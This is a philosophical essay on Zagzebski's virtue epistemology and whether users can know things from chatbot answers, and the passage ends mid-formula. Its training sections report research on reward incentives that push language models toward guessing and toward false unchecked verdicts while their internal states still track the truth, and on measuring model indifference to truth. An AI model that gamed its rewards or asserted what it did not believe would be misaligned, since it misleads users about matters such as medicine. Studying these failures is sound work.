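# Zagzebski's virtue epistemology and trust in AI answers

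## Reliability, testimony and language models: the background

Virtue epistemology is the part of the theory of knowledge that judges a belief by the qualities of the believer, such as how well she sees and remembers, how carefully she inquires, and what she wants out of inquiry. Linda Zagzebski, an important early contributor, holds that an intellectual virtue combines a motive, the love of truth, with reliable success in reaching it. She also holds that a careful person may let a more reliable source settle what she believes. Zagzebski wrote little about machines, but large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now answer questions on almost any subject in ordinary language, and their users have to decide how much to trust the answers.

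Suppose a woman who has taken one medicine for years wants to add an over-the-counter one. She asks a chatbot whether the two are safe together. It replies in clear, fluent prose that they are, and explains why. She has no training in pharmacology and cannot judge the explanation. Should she believe the answer? If she does, and it is true, does she know that the medicines are safe together?

### Knowledge, luck and reliability

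A lucky guess can be true, but it is not knowledge. Philosophers traditionally held that knowledge also requires justification, until Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a justified belief can still be true only by chance. Zagzebski (1994) gives a medical example in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*. Dr Jones has excellent evidence that her patient Smith has virus X. He has all the symptoms, they fit no other known virus, and his antibody levels are very high. In fact, an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. But Smith has also just caught virus X, too recently for it to show. Dr Jones has a true belief and good evidence, but she does not know that Smith has the virus, because her evidence has nothing to do with the infection that makes her belief true.

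The case follows a general method, which takes a justified belief that bad luck has made false and adds a second, unrelated piece of luck that makes it true. Zagzebski argues that this method works against any theory that defines knowledge as true belief plus some further condition, as long as a false belief can also meet that condition. Even a source that is right 99 times in 100 allows such cases, because it is sometimes wrong. The woman with the medicines could easily be in Dr Jones's position. The chatbot might confuse two drugs with similar names and be right only because the pair she asked about happens to be safe.

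In *What Is Justified Belief?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (1979) argued that a belief's justification depends on the reliability of the process that causes it, a view called reliabilism. Beliefs formed by wishful thinking, hunches or hasty generalization are unjustified because these processes often produce errors, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true beliefs. Justification comes in degrees because reliability does. A good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards justifies a belief more than a distant glimpse, because close looks are wrong less often. A justified belief can still be false, since the process doesn't have to be perfectly reliable. The believer also doesn't have to know that her process is reliable or be able to defend it.

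It is hard to say which process a person is using. The woman is believing a chatbot, but she is also believing this particular model about drug interactions, and perhaps believing this model about two common drugs with web search switched on. The share of true answers may differ for each description, and Goldman admitted that he had no precise rule for choosing among the descriptions (philosophers now call this the generality problem). He did consider the case of an infallible Pope. Inferring whatever the Pope asserts would then be a perfectly reliable process, yet people would not regard the resulting beliefs as justified. To exclude such a process, Goldman suggested counting only processes that accept inputs with any content. By the same reasoning, "believe whatever this chatbot outputs" looks too narrow, even for a superb chatbot, and one would instead assess a more general habit, such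 as accepting reports from sources one has found accurate. Goldman also confined the process, with some hesitation, to events inside the believer's nervous system. That would exclude the model's computation, so the assessment would depend mainly on how the user handles what appears on her screen.

Many philosophers think reliability alone is not enough for knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* recounts Keith Lehrer's case of Mr Truetemp, who has an accurate thermometer in his head that a surgeon put there without telling him. It gives him correct beliefs about the temperature. Because the process is reliable, a determined reliabilist has to accept that he knows the temperature, even though he seems to believe blindly. A chatbot user is in a better position because she can see where her belief came from, but not a much better one if she has no idea how good that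 source is.

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to think the belief false, from undercutting defeaters, which only take away its support. If Mary sees what looks like a sheep in a field and the owner tells her there are no sheep there, her belief is rebutted. If a factory visitor sees widgets that look red and the superintendent explains that red lamps are shining on them, the visitor's belief is undercut, because the widgets may still be red but their look is no longer evidence of it. Similarly, a pharmacist who tells the woman that her two medicines interact gives her a rebutting defeater. Learning instead that the chatbot often confuses brand names would undercut its answer and leave her with no reason to think it true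 or false. Some philosophers also count facts the believer has never heard of as defeaters. On their view, an unnoticed mix-up of names would leave her belief justified but stop it from being knowledge.

### Abilities and traits

Virtue epistemologists explain the standing of a belief by the qualities of the person who holds it. They disagree about which qualities matter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Epistemology* describes the usual division into two groups. One, which includes Ernest Sosa and John Greco, counts reliable faculties such as eyesight and memory as virtues. Zagzebski, Lorraine Code and James Montmarquet belong to the other, which understands virtues as traits a person cultivates, such as conscientiousness and open-mindedness.

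Much of the field nonetheless shares a formula: to know something is to believe the truth *because of* one's intellectual virtue. This is meant to rule out cases like that of Dr Jones, who is right by coincidence and not because of her skill at diagnosis. Sosa compares belief to an archer's shot, which is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it shows skill, and apt if it hits because of that skill. Knowledge, for him, is apt belief. His scheme covers anything with an aim, even a heartbeat, which nobody intends, so it does not require a motive. Zagzebski's account of intellectual virtue does, and the two families therefore differ in how they apply to machines.

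Some critics find the division pointless, since a full theory seems to need both sorts of virtue. Good eyesight explains how someone knows that a bus is coming, while courage and perseverance may be needed to explain how an investigator reached a hard-to-find truth. A chatbot's answer raises a different difficulty for the formula. If the woman comes to believe truly that her medicines are safe together, it is unclear whose virtue explains why her belief is true. The candidates include the pharmacologists whose work went into the training text, the model (if it can have virtues), and the woman herself, for picking a decent source.

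### Believing what one is told

Most of what anyone knows about history or medicine came from other people. Philosophers call this testimony, which means one party telling another that something is so. Whether a chatbot's output counts as *telling* is disputed, but the older debate about when a hearer may believe a human speaker already shows why the answer matters.

Reductionists, whose view goes back to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable before she can justifiably believe what he says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* formulates the view as also requiring that those reasons not ultimately rest on more testimony and that the hearer have no undefeated defeater. The main motive is to avoid gullibility, since without such a rule one could justifiably believe any random blogger. Global reductionists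 require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Hardly anyone could gather that evidence first-hand, and reliability varies by topic, since people are much more reliable about their own taste in music than about politics. Local reductionists require only evidence that this speaker is reliable on this occasion. Even that may be too much to require, since a traveller who has just arrived in a foreign country seems entitled to believe a stranger's directions to her hotel, though she knows next to nothing about the stranger.

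Anti-reductionists say that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless she has a defeater. Thomas Reid, an early defender of this view, thought that people are naturally disposed to tell the truth and to believe what they hear, and that they have some sense of when not to trust. The standard reply is Jennifer Lackey's story in which aliens drop a notebook, written in what appears to be English, which reports that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no reason to doubt the report but no reason to believe it either, so believing it seems irrational. Hybrid views require that the speaker in fact be reliable and that the hearer have only enough reason to make her trust not irrational.

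The woman with the medicines would find the reductionist standard hard to meet. Her good experiences with the chatbot's recipes are little evidence that it is reliable about drugs. A published accuracy score would help, but the score is itself testimony, so her justification must ultimately rest on things she has observed. Anti-reductionism lets her trust the chatbot by default, but if she has read that chatbots sometimes invent facts, she has an undercutting defeater and needs a reason to discount it. In practice, an informed user may therefore have to meet much the same standard on either view. Reid based default trust on a fact about human nature, and whether anything in a chatbot could justify such trust depends on how developers build it.

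### How a model comes to answer questions

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers fit a language model to an enormous body of text so that it gives high probability to the word that actually comes next. This process doesn't reward truth as such, but the model still learns to produce true statements because much of what people write is true.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that language models would produce plausible falsehoods even if their training text contained no errors. They use the model to classify an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, counting a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least twice its misclassification rate, minus two corrections. These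 are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities fit its training text. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns that make errors easy to classify, but birthdays follow no pattern. In a simplified setting, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, models rarely err on the capitals of countries, which appear many times. Questions about two very common medicines are presumably more like questions about capitals, and those about two rare medicines more like questions about birthdays, although pharmacology has patterns that birthdays lack.

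The next stage often uses human ratings. People compare answers, and developers train the model toward the kind that people prefer, commonly using a second model to predict the ratings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same analysis, credits such methods with reducing errors like conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the training rewards answers that raters approve of. Their approval follows truth only as far as they can recognize it, and a rater who knows no pharmacology is in the same position as the woman at her screen.

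Developers can also have a program grade a model's answers, which *KARL* (2026) distinguishes from training on preferences. The program might compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. This is the only stage of training that can reward truth directly, and it can do so only for answers the program can check. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied small models on a task where only one of the two possible answers can be checked. A model asked whether a short program is correct can answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a checker can confirm. No test can confirm "correct", because a program that passes its tests may still have faults. Suppose the reward is *b* for an unchecked "correct" and *r* for a confirmed fault, and the model's attempts to show a fault succeed with probability *p*. On a faulty program,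 "correct" always earns *b*, while "buggy" earns *pr* on average. So training should preserve the true verdict when *pr* is greater than *b*.

That simple rule held up well across seven conditions covering logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. The unchecked verdict never took over in runs above the line. Below it, the verdict often did, unless training raised the success rate fast enough. Raising the reward for faults did not fix this, since at three times the break-even reward both code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In one set of logic puzzles, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity still recovered the truth after the model's answers had turned false. Bottman and Oblomkov do not discuss medicine, but "safe together" resembles "correct" in that one well-documented reaction can refute it, while no single finding can establish it.

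Under right-or-wrong scoring, the answer "I don't know" earns nothing, while a guess might earn a point, and developers choose between models partly by such scores. Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues also point out that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini but had an error rate above three quarters, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it abstained more. The best reward for abstaining evidently depends on the set-up. In the experiments of *TruthRL* (2025), a penalty for abstaining raised the rate of false answers, a bonus produced too many abstentions, and a neutral score worked best. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which gave small models medical exam questions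 as well as mathematics, a moderate reward for "I don't know" could cut false answers on the medical questions without a severe loss of accuracy.

Many products give the model a search engine or other tools. In a search, software fetches web pages and puts their text into the model's input, and the model composes an answer from it. If the answer follows the page, it can be as good as a regulator's leaflet or as bad as a forum post. Kalai and colleagues count such retrieval among the effective remedies, but it does not change how answers are scored. Some questions will remain unanswerable even with search, and on those the usual scoring still favours a guess.

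The woman can see almost none of this in the paragraph on her screen. Somebody has to measure how often the model is right about medicines, and whether it is right more often when it sounds confident. Her case also raises three separate questions. The first is whether the source is good enough on questions like hers. The second is whether her way of trusting it is good enough, or whether she would have believed an equally fluent paragraph from a much worse model. The third is what she gains if all goes well, which could be a true belief, knowledge, or some understanding of why the two medicines are safe together. The first two can have different answers, since a person who would believe anything may be using a very accurate model, and a careful user may be unlucky in her source. Even if the model is good and she is careful, she may learn only that the two medicines are safe together and not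 why, which won't help her when the doctor prescribes a third.

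## Zagzebski's account of intellectual virtue

In the case of the two medicines, any reliability comes from the chatbot and any care comes from the woman. In her theory of knowledge, Zagzebski looks for both in one person. She set out the theory in *Virtues of the Mind* (1996), which was inspired by Aristotle's ethics. Aristotle starts from what a good person is like and judges single acts in that light. Zagzebski likewise starts from what a good thinker is like and uses that to define justified belief and knowledge.

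### Motive and success

Zagzebski defines a virtue as "a deep and enduring acquired excellence of a person" (quoted in Baehr, 2006, *Character in Epistemology*). It involves a characteristic motive to bring about some end and reliable success in doing so. A compassionate person, for example, wants to relieve other people's suffering and usually succeeds.

Zagzebski defines a motive as an emotion that starts and directs an action. All intellectual virtues share an ultimate end, "cognitive contact with reality", which covers truth, knowledge and understanding. Each virtue also has its own more immediate aim. An open-minded person tries to consider the merits of views that conflict with hers, and an intellectually courageous person tries to hold on to well-supported beliefs under pressure. Both do so because they care about getting things right.

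The word "acquired" excludes natural faculties such as good eyesight. As Battaly explains in *What is Virtue Epistemology?*, Zagzebski thinks that people deserve praise for having a virtue and blame for lacking it, but nobody blames a person for poor eyesight. She also separates virtues from skills, such as a command of grammar. Unlike a skill, a virtue has a contrary, which is a vice. Skills serve virtues by making a well-motivated person effective.

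Suppose Dr Jones, the physician in the virus case, has the virtue of thoroughness. She acquired it through years of practice, and it is ingrained enough that she stays thorough through a long night shift. She wants to find out what is wrong with her patients, so she looks for symptoms that don't fit her first guess, and her examinations usually find what matters. A colleague who had the same motivation but kept ordering the wrong tests would lack the virtue, as would one who worked through an excellent checklist only because the hospital audits it.

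### Justified belief and knowledge

A thorough doctor can have a careless day, and a careless one can be thorough for once. To evaluate single beliefs, Zagzebski therefore needs a further concept, the *act of intellectual virtue*. Zagzebski, in *What is Knowledge?*, a chapter that followed the book, sets three conditions for it:

- The act arises from the motive of some intellectual virtue.
- It is what people with that virtue characteristically do in the circumstances.
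- It reaches the truth because of these features.

In the book, she wrote of what a virtuous person "would (probably) do". She changed this because what such a person would probably do may have nothing to do with the virtue. For example, thorough doctors probably drink coffee on night shifts, but not because they are thorough.

Zagzebski defines knowledge as belief arising out of acts of intellectual virtue. She doesn't need to add that the belief is true, because an act that fails to reach the truth is not an act of intellectual virtue in her sense.

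Suppose a patient comes to Dr Jones with an ordinary case of virus X. Her motive is to find out what is wrong with him. She takes a full history, orders an antibody test and considers other viruses, as thorough doctors characteristically do. She concludes that he has virus X, and since his infection produced the antibodies she found, her thoroughness brings her to the truth. She therefore knows that he has the virus. A student doctor who did all this for the first time could know it too. Zagzebski doesn't require a knower to possess the virtue already, because that would deny knowledge to young children and possibly to many adults.

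Justified belief requires much less. A belief is justified if someone who had intellectually virtuous motives and understood the situation as a virtuous person would might hold it in the same circumstances. In *Responses*, her replies to five critics of the book, Zagzebski (2000) explains that "justified" here means permissible, so the believer need not deserve praise. A colleague who glances at the patient's chart and says "virus X" therefore has a justified belief if a careful doctor with that chart might have concluded the same.

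One of the critics, Hilary Kornblith, objected that on this definition people can be justified without believing for the right reasons. Kornblith's example is Jack, who rejects determinism (roughly, the view that earlier events fix everything that happens) but doesn't know that the experts reject it too. Zagzebski accepts that Jack's belief is justified, since she thinks he is surely permitted to believe what all the experts believe. But if someone infers from crazy beliefs about UFOs that one has landed in her backyard, her conclusion is unjustified however well it follows, because a virtuous person would not hold those beliefs.

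By this standard, the woman's belief about her medicines could be justified even if she would have believed any fluent paragraph, as long as a careful person in her place might have believed this one. Whether she trusts well depends on her motive and on what she actually did, which Zagzebski's account considers only when it defines an act of virtue.

### Why a lucky diagnosis is not knowledge

Zagzebski's recipe for Gettier cases starts with a false belief, but an act of intellectual virtue, as she defines it, cannot produce one. She could have ruled out false beliefs simply by adding truth to her definition, but the phrase "because of" in the definition also excludes Dr Jones's diagnosis, which is true by luck.

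In that case, Dr Jones holds her belief because of her good motives and careful work, but the belief is true because of a new infection that her work did not detect. Zagzebski suggests, as a rough test, asking what would have happened in very similar circumstances. If Smith had not happened to catch virus X, Dr Jones would have done the same things for the same reasons and been wrong.

Zagzebski offers a parallel from ethics. A judge who loves justice follows a faultless procedure but, by bad luck, convicts the wrong man. Someone then secretly swaps the prisoner for the real killer, so the judge ends up sentencing the right person. The judge acted well and got the outcome he wanted, but he does not get the praise he would have earned by finding the right man guilty. If this is right, people already distinguish reaching an end *because of* one's good conduct from merely reaching it *after*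 good conduct, and the theory of knowledge relies on the same distinction.

Zagzebski admits, however, that she knows of no adequate analysis of "because of", and that her test about similar circumstances doesn't supply one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some critics find this approach uninformative for that reason. They have a point, since the account depends largely on that phrase. The test still gives usable answers in clear cases. If the chatbot mixes up two drug names and is right by coincidence, the woman's care does not explain why her belief is true, and a better analysis of the phrase probably wouldn't change that.

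Baehr describes a harder case, in which a scholar of medieval literature, who is above all open-minded and humble, is trying to find out who wrote an obscure mystical text. Most of the evidence points to a certain man. The scholar consults his colleagues, not knowing that they have been influenced by a thinker who holds that men are incapable of mystical experience. They tell him confidently that the author was a woman. He distrusts his own judgment, accepts their view, and happens to be right. His motives are virtuous, he acts as open-minded and humble people do, and he reaches the truth as a result, yet he plainly doesn't know that the author was a woman.

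Baehr suggests that Zagzebski could require acts of *all* the virtues relevant to the situation. A scholar who was also sensitive to evidence and tenacious would have kept his well-supported but false belief, and the theory would correctly deny him knowledge. The drawbacks are that somebody has to say which virtues are relevant and that knowledge becomes harder to get. These drawbacks seem acceptable for any theory meant to cover trust in a source. The scholar's mistake was to be receptive to informants without noticing that they had gone wrong, and a chatbot user who is only receptive runs the same risk.

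### Half a reliabilist

Zagzebski's account of intellectual virtue is partly reliabilist. She says that nobody would count open-mindedness or carefulness as a virtue without thinking that it leads to truth, and her definition of knowledge is close to Sosa's "true belief held out of intellectual virtue". But she also thinks a virtue includes a motive, the desire for truth. In *Virtues in Epistemology*, Greco conceives of virtues as "reliable cognitive abilities or powers", which don't require that desire.

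Zagzebski and Greco argued the point in a symposium on her book in the January 2000 issue of *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Greco described a person who is never fair-minded, open-minded, careful or thorough, but who is almost never wrong on certain subjects and does better on them than people who have all those qualities. In Greco's view, this person has knowledge without those qualities, because reliable character is enough for it.

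Zagzebski replied that the person does not know: "Mere machine-like reliability in getting to the truth is not sufficient for knowledge." She compared him to a savant who produces right answers with no idea how. She was less sure about a mathematical genius who performs no acts of intellectual virtue, and wanted to hear more about how the genius reaches her results. If the genius can say nothing about it, she is no better placed than the savant. But Zagzebski thought a genius was more likely to have unusual virtues than to have none.

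Zagzebski conceded that this clash of intuitions would be hard to resolve. It is much like the clash over Mr Truetemp and the thermometer in his head, and neither side has an argument here that should persuade the other. Baehr, who rejects her definition on other grounds, also thinks Greco's example has limited force, because so many philosophers share her verdict on the savant.

Her reply has limited implications for actual machines, for two reasons. The phrase "machine-like" describes a human being who gets things right as a machine might, not a device. And when Greco brought up non-human thinkers, Zagzebski answered that other intelligent species might have different virtues, and that she was offering a theory of *human* knowledge, not an analysis of the concept of knowledge. It would therefore be a mistake to use her definition to argue that a language model cannot know anything because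 it lacks human motives. *What is Knowledge?* supports a more direct argument for the same conclusion, since it describes knowledge as a relation between a *conscious* subject and some part of reality, but that argument depends on whether the model is conscious rather than on its motives.

The motive she requires of people is also less lofty than "love of truth" suggests. Another critic, Amélie Rorty, pointed out that the best attorney may be driven by greed. Zagzebski answered that a greedy lawyer can have knowledge as long as he wants the truth, even if only as a means to money, and does what virtuous inquirers do. In ordinary perception, the motive can be weak and unconscious. A virtuous person who looks at a white wall believes it is white without staring at it for a long time or consulting authorities on the colour of walls. She only needs to stay alert to any sign that something is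 wrong with her eyes or the surroundings.

Even so, some knowledge seems to need no motive at all. Baehr imagines working at a desk at night when the electricity fails. He automatically believes that the room has gone dark, whatever he wants at that moment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* adds the example of a torturer who wants only to drive people insane and thereby learns how long it takes. Zagzebski could treat him like the greedy lawyer if he were curious about the answer, but not if he learns it only as a by-product. On cases like the blackout, she says only that such perception may be low-grade knowledge, or too low-grade to count as knowledge. That answer is hard to accept, since few things are more certain to a person than that the lights have just gone out. Her definition seems to work better for knowledge that takes some inquiry, which includes most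 of what people ask a chatbot about.

Greco also argued that acts of virtue are not *enough* for knowledge. Someone might once do what a careful person does, yet have no tendency to do it again. Zagzebski replied that the motive requirement rules out such flukes, since the person has to reach the truth because of her motive as well as her method. But Baehr points out that motives can be fleeting too. A weak mathematics student who is elated by a recent exam result may care about an equation for ten minutes, hit on the right method and solve it. Zagzebski left open the possibility that Greco was right, and this gap matters to anyone who wants to rely on the student later.

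According to Zagzebski, William Alston objected to her treating "virtue" as a success term, one that applies only to people who actually achieve the virtue's end. James Montmarquet likewise leaves reliability out of the definition of intellectual virtue and suggests that innovativeness, for example, is an unreliable virtue. Zagzebski's counterexample is a man moved by kindness but so inept that he systematically hurts people's feelings. She says he lacks the virtue of kindness, though others would call him kind but clumsy. She thinks morality has two purposes, to judge the condition of the heart and to make the world better, and she doesn't want to give up either, though she grants that reasonable people differ.

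In contrast to Alston, Rorty held that virtues are just reliable habits. Alston's version would be less useful for deciding whom to believe. If a sincere inquirer who is usually wrong can still be intellectually virtuous, then learning that a source is virtuous gives a hearer little reason to believe it.

### The espresso argument

The dispute with Greco rested on intuitions about a savant. Three years later, Zagzebski offered an argument against reliabilism that does not depend on them. It starts from a puzzle as old as Plato's *Meno*. A traveller with a true belief about the road to Larissa gets there just as surely as one who knows the way, so why is knowledge better? In outline, the argument in Zagzebski's *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good* runs as follows:

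1. Knowing something is better than merely having a true belief about it.
2. Reliability has no value of its own. A reliable espresso maker is good because espresso is good, but a tap that drips reliably is not good, because dripping is not.
3. A good product makes a reliable source valuable, but the source's reliability does not then make the product any better. If the espresso tastes good, it makes no difference whether the machine usually works.
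4. So if knowledge were only true belief from a reliable source, it would be no better than true belief.
5. A source that is valuable for some other reason doesn't help, as long as the belief is its output. A fine machine does not improve the coffee, and neither does giving the machine credit for it.
6. The extra value must therefore belong to the state of knowing itself, and knowledge cannot be something the knower turns out as a machine turns out coffee.

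Zagzebski rejects what she calls the machine-product model of belief, which she finds in Goldman, Alston, Sosa and others, who often speak of beliefs as "outputs". Her argument against it applies to any reliable source, whether a process, a faculty or a whole person. It also applies to her own theory if one values the virtues only for the true beliefs they produce.

Zagzebski proposes instead that knowing relates to the knower "not as product to machine but as act to agent". An act is part of the person who does it and gets some of its value from that person's motive. Saving a drowning child out of concern for the child is better than doing it to avoid testifying to the police, even though the child is equally safe either way. If believing is like acting, a true belief that comes from love of truth is better than the same belief held without that motive.

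The motive matters more when other people depend on the belief. Zagzebski argues that when something of moral importance is at stake in an act, it is morally important that the belief behind the act be true, and wrong to form the belief in a way that neglects this. On this view, a mother who wants to give the two medicines to her child owes it to the child to care whether the chatbot's answer is correct.

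The negative part of the argument is stronger than the positive part. Zagzebski notes that one could also reject the machine-product model by identifying knowledge with the whole process that ends in the belief, so that the value of the process counts directly. She also accepts that reliabilists can avoid her argument if they value a keen eye or a good memory for more than its reliability, though she thinks "reliabilism" is then a misleading name for their theory.

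### Whether a reliable source makes a belief better

Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson gave the strongest reliabilist reply in 2009. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they grant that reliability is valuable only as a means to truth, but argue that someone who knows something is likely to form more true beliefs later than someone who was merely right. The person who knows used a reliable process, and that process will probably still be available when similar questions come up.

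Suppose two people each get a true answer about their medicines, one from a model that is right on 95% of such questions and the other from a model that is right on 60%. They are equally well off now, but if each asks the same model ten more questions of the same kind, the first can expect nine or ten true answers and the second about six. Reliability alone accounts for this large difference.

The reply fails where there is no relevant future. The circumstances may never recur, the process may be about to disappear, or the believer may be on her deathbed. A chatbot user faces the second case whenever a developer replaces the model. Goldman and Olsson add that people came to prize knowledge because it usually brings further true beliefs, and now prize it even when it doesn't. This may well explain why people think knowledge is better in the deathbed case, but it doesn't show that it is.

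Zagzebski could accept nearly all of this. Someone with a good espresso machine is better off than someone who got one good cup from a bad machine, but the two cups taste the same. Goldman and Olsson have found value in *having a reliable source*, while she was asking about the value of the belief a person already has. Whether this objection defeats them depends on whether the first step of her argument requires knowledge to be better than true belief in every case or only as a rule. They have explained only why it is better as a rule, though with fewer assumptions than she needs. That weaker reading is surely the relevant one for a person choosing which chatbot to consult, because she will have more questions later.

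Berit Brogaard's reply disputes the claim that a source adds no value to its product. People value a genuine Picasso more than a flawless counterfeit, so where a thing comes from can make it more valuable. Zagzebski does not deny this, but she says that value passes from cause to effect only when there is some internal connection between them, like the one between a motive and an act. The example doesn't help reliabilism much in any case, because people prize a Picasso for who painted it, and a good forger may well be the more reliable painter.

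Her own solution faces a similar worry. An artist's love of beauty does not necessarily make the sculpture better, so it is unclear why love of truth should make a belief better. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the sculpture point from Patrick Bondy, who raised it against a related theory. Zagzebski has to answer that a belief is like the act of sculpting, not the finished sculpture. Alston doubted that people control their beliefs well enough for that. Zagzebski replied that a virtuous person is motivated to get the truth, and to be careful and fair in looking for it, but need not be motivated to hold any particular belief. She places responsibility mainly in the traits that give rise to a belief, not in a moment of choice.

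This is convincing for a diagnosis that took a week of tests, but much less convincing for the blackout. Believing a chatbot can resemble either case. The woman may read the answer, notice that it gives no doses, and check the leaflet in the box, or she may glance at the word "safe" and find that she already believes it.

### Keeping success without the motive

Greco requires reliable success for intellectual virtue, but not the motive. On this view, a savant has intellectual virtue in his subject, and a language model could in principle have it on drug interactions, whether or not it has any motives. One would test this by measuring how often the model is right, on which questions and under what conditions.

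Zagzebski's remarks give some support to judging sources in this way. She says that people who hire a greedy attorney care how likely the attorney is to succeed at the job, not whether the attorney has knowledge. She was not discussing chatbots, but a user who only wants a correct answer can likewise judge a chatbot by its record, without first deciding whether it has virtues or knows anything. A source that lacks a virtuous motive isn't necessarily less accurate, since success also takes ability and luck, and Zagzebski doesn't claim that the motive even makes success likely.

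One drawback of a pure success theory is that it leaves out the credit due to careful people who turn out to be wrong. If Smith has only the unknown virus, Dr Jones's belief is false, but Zagzebski can still call it admirable because of its motive. A pure success theorist can say only that Dr Jones's method usually works but failed this time, which can also be true of a good thermometer.

Sources may also differ in what they do when their usual method stops working. If the light seems odd, the person looking at the white wall will check, because she wants to be right about the wall and isn't attached to her way of finding out. A source's accuracy score under normal conditions doesn't show whether it has any such tendency, so one would have to test for it separately.

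Looking only at a source's success leaves out the user's motives, and this is the largest loss. Suppose two people ask the same excellent chatbot whether two medicines are safe together, and both believe its true answer. One wants to know whether they are safe. The other wants to hear that they are, and would have stopped reading at any hint of a problem. There was no such hint, so judged only by the success of their source, they did equally well. On Zagzebski's account, the second person did not reach the truth out of a desire for it, so she lacks the knowledge that the first may have.

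## Can a language model have intellectual virtues?

If an intellectual virtue takes a motive as well as success, there is a short argument that no language model has one:

1. An intellectual virtue includes a motive to reach the truth.
2. A language model has no such motive.
3. So a language model has no intellectual virtues, however accurate it is.

The argument combines Zagzebski's definition with a common view of what language models are. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject either her definition or that view. A model without virtues could still be right about the two medicines 99 times in 100. But the woman would lose a reason to expect anything beyond that record, such as a tendency to look again when something about her question is odd.

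### Ability without a motive

Greco and Sosa, who require only a stable ability, would reject the first step, but the model must still have that ability. In *Virtues for AI*, the philosopher Jakob Ohlhorst applies both families of virtue to machines, and thinks that early chatbots such as ChatGPT and Bard had neither kind on factual questions. They were not sensitive to their own mistakes, and they might have produced the same statement even if it had been false. They did reliably write plausible text, which Ohlhorst counts as a practical virtue at best, like the sharpness of a knife.

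A more accurate system can still have a very narrow ability. Ohlhorst's example is IBM's Watson, built to diagnose cancer from clinical data, which might give an arbitrary answer if given a photograph of the Teletubbies. A doctor would notice that the photograph wasn't a scan. Noticing this is a different ability from reading scans, and a high score on scans is evidence only of the ability to read them.

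Sosa recognizes *auxiliary* competences, which don't produce true beliefs directly but put a person where her other abilities can. For example, curiosity might make someone climb a mountain, where her eyesight gives her true beliefs about the view. Ohlhorst suggests that an add-on that made ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia was an auxiliary competence. That seems generous, since the add-on would run whether or not there was any reason for doubt, while the person looking at Zagzebski's white wall checks *because* the light seems odd.

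Ohlhorst also contrasts an old-fashioned rule-based program, which only executes its rules, with a responsible agent. When the agent hears a rule and the reason for it, she weighs the rule against other considerations and may work out new rules of her own. Ohlhorst thinks a system able to take in new rules or reasons in this way would be a real step towards the more demanding kind of virtue.

Models have since taken much of that step. A user can now give a model a rule and the reason for it in ordinary language, and the model will often apply the rule sensibly to cases it doesn't mention. Ohlhorst's remark that machine-learning models cannot reason, plan or investigate is out of date. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some components of AI research, although people remained involved.

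In the short abstract *Dual Virtues for AI Systems?*, Ohlhorst explains why a competent system would need both sorts of virtue. People's fast, automatic thinking is excellent when it is reliable, and their slow, controlled thinking is excellent when it investigates well and monitors the rest. A thinker with only the fast kind would be limited to the settings where it happens to work, while one with only the slow kind would have to sort through raw perceptual data before believing anything. Ohlhorst classes statistical models as fast and rule-based programs as slow. A current language model that writes out several pages of reasoning before it answers doesn't fit neatly into either category.

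One could also assess AI one virtue at a time, as Van Eyghen (2025) does in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*. Van Eyghen thinks AI could become better than people in visual accuracy and fairness, while people will probably remain better in creativity and intellectual autonomy.

These points are compatible with Zagzebski's view, since a model can have reliabilist virtues in some subjects and no virtues in her sense. Much of the disagreement disappears once people specify which sense they mean. The remaining question is whether a model could have anything like the motive she requires.

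### The charge of indifference

In 2024, the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater made the best-known case that models have no motive to reach the truth, arguing that ChatGPT produces "bullshit". They used the word as the philosopher Harry Frankfurt did, to mean speech produced without regard for whether it is true. A student bluffing about a book he hasn't read is bullshitting in this sense, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.

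"ChatGPT is bullshit" argues that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they presumably match its design, and its designers built it to produce text like the text people write. It will often be right, because true sentences are often likely ones, but a good bluffer is also often right without caring about the truth. The paper calls text produced with this indifference "soft" bullshit. It suggests more tentatively that ChatGPT also produces "hard" bullshit, which misleads people about what the speaker is doing, because ChatGPT presents itself as a normal partner in conversation.

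The three philosophers are right that a device with no intentions doesn't care about the facts, but this part of the dilemma doesn't settle how closely the device's output depends on them, which somebody deciding whether to rely on it needs to know. A thermometer has no intentions and is in that sense indifferent to the temperature, yet its reading follows the temperature closely. The other part of the dilemma depends on what developers train a model to do, which has changed since ChatGPT appeared.

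Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turned indifference into something one can measure. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief. Then they look at whether the model claims the same thing when it talks to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*|,

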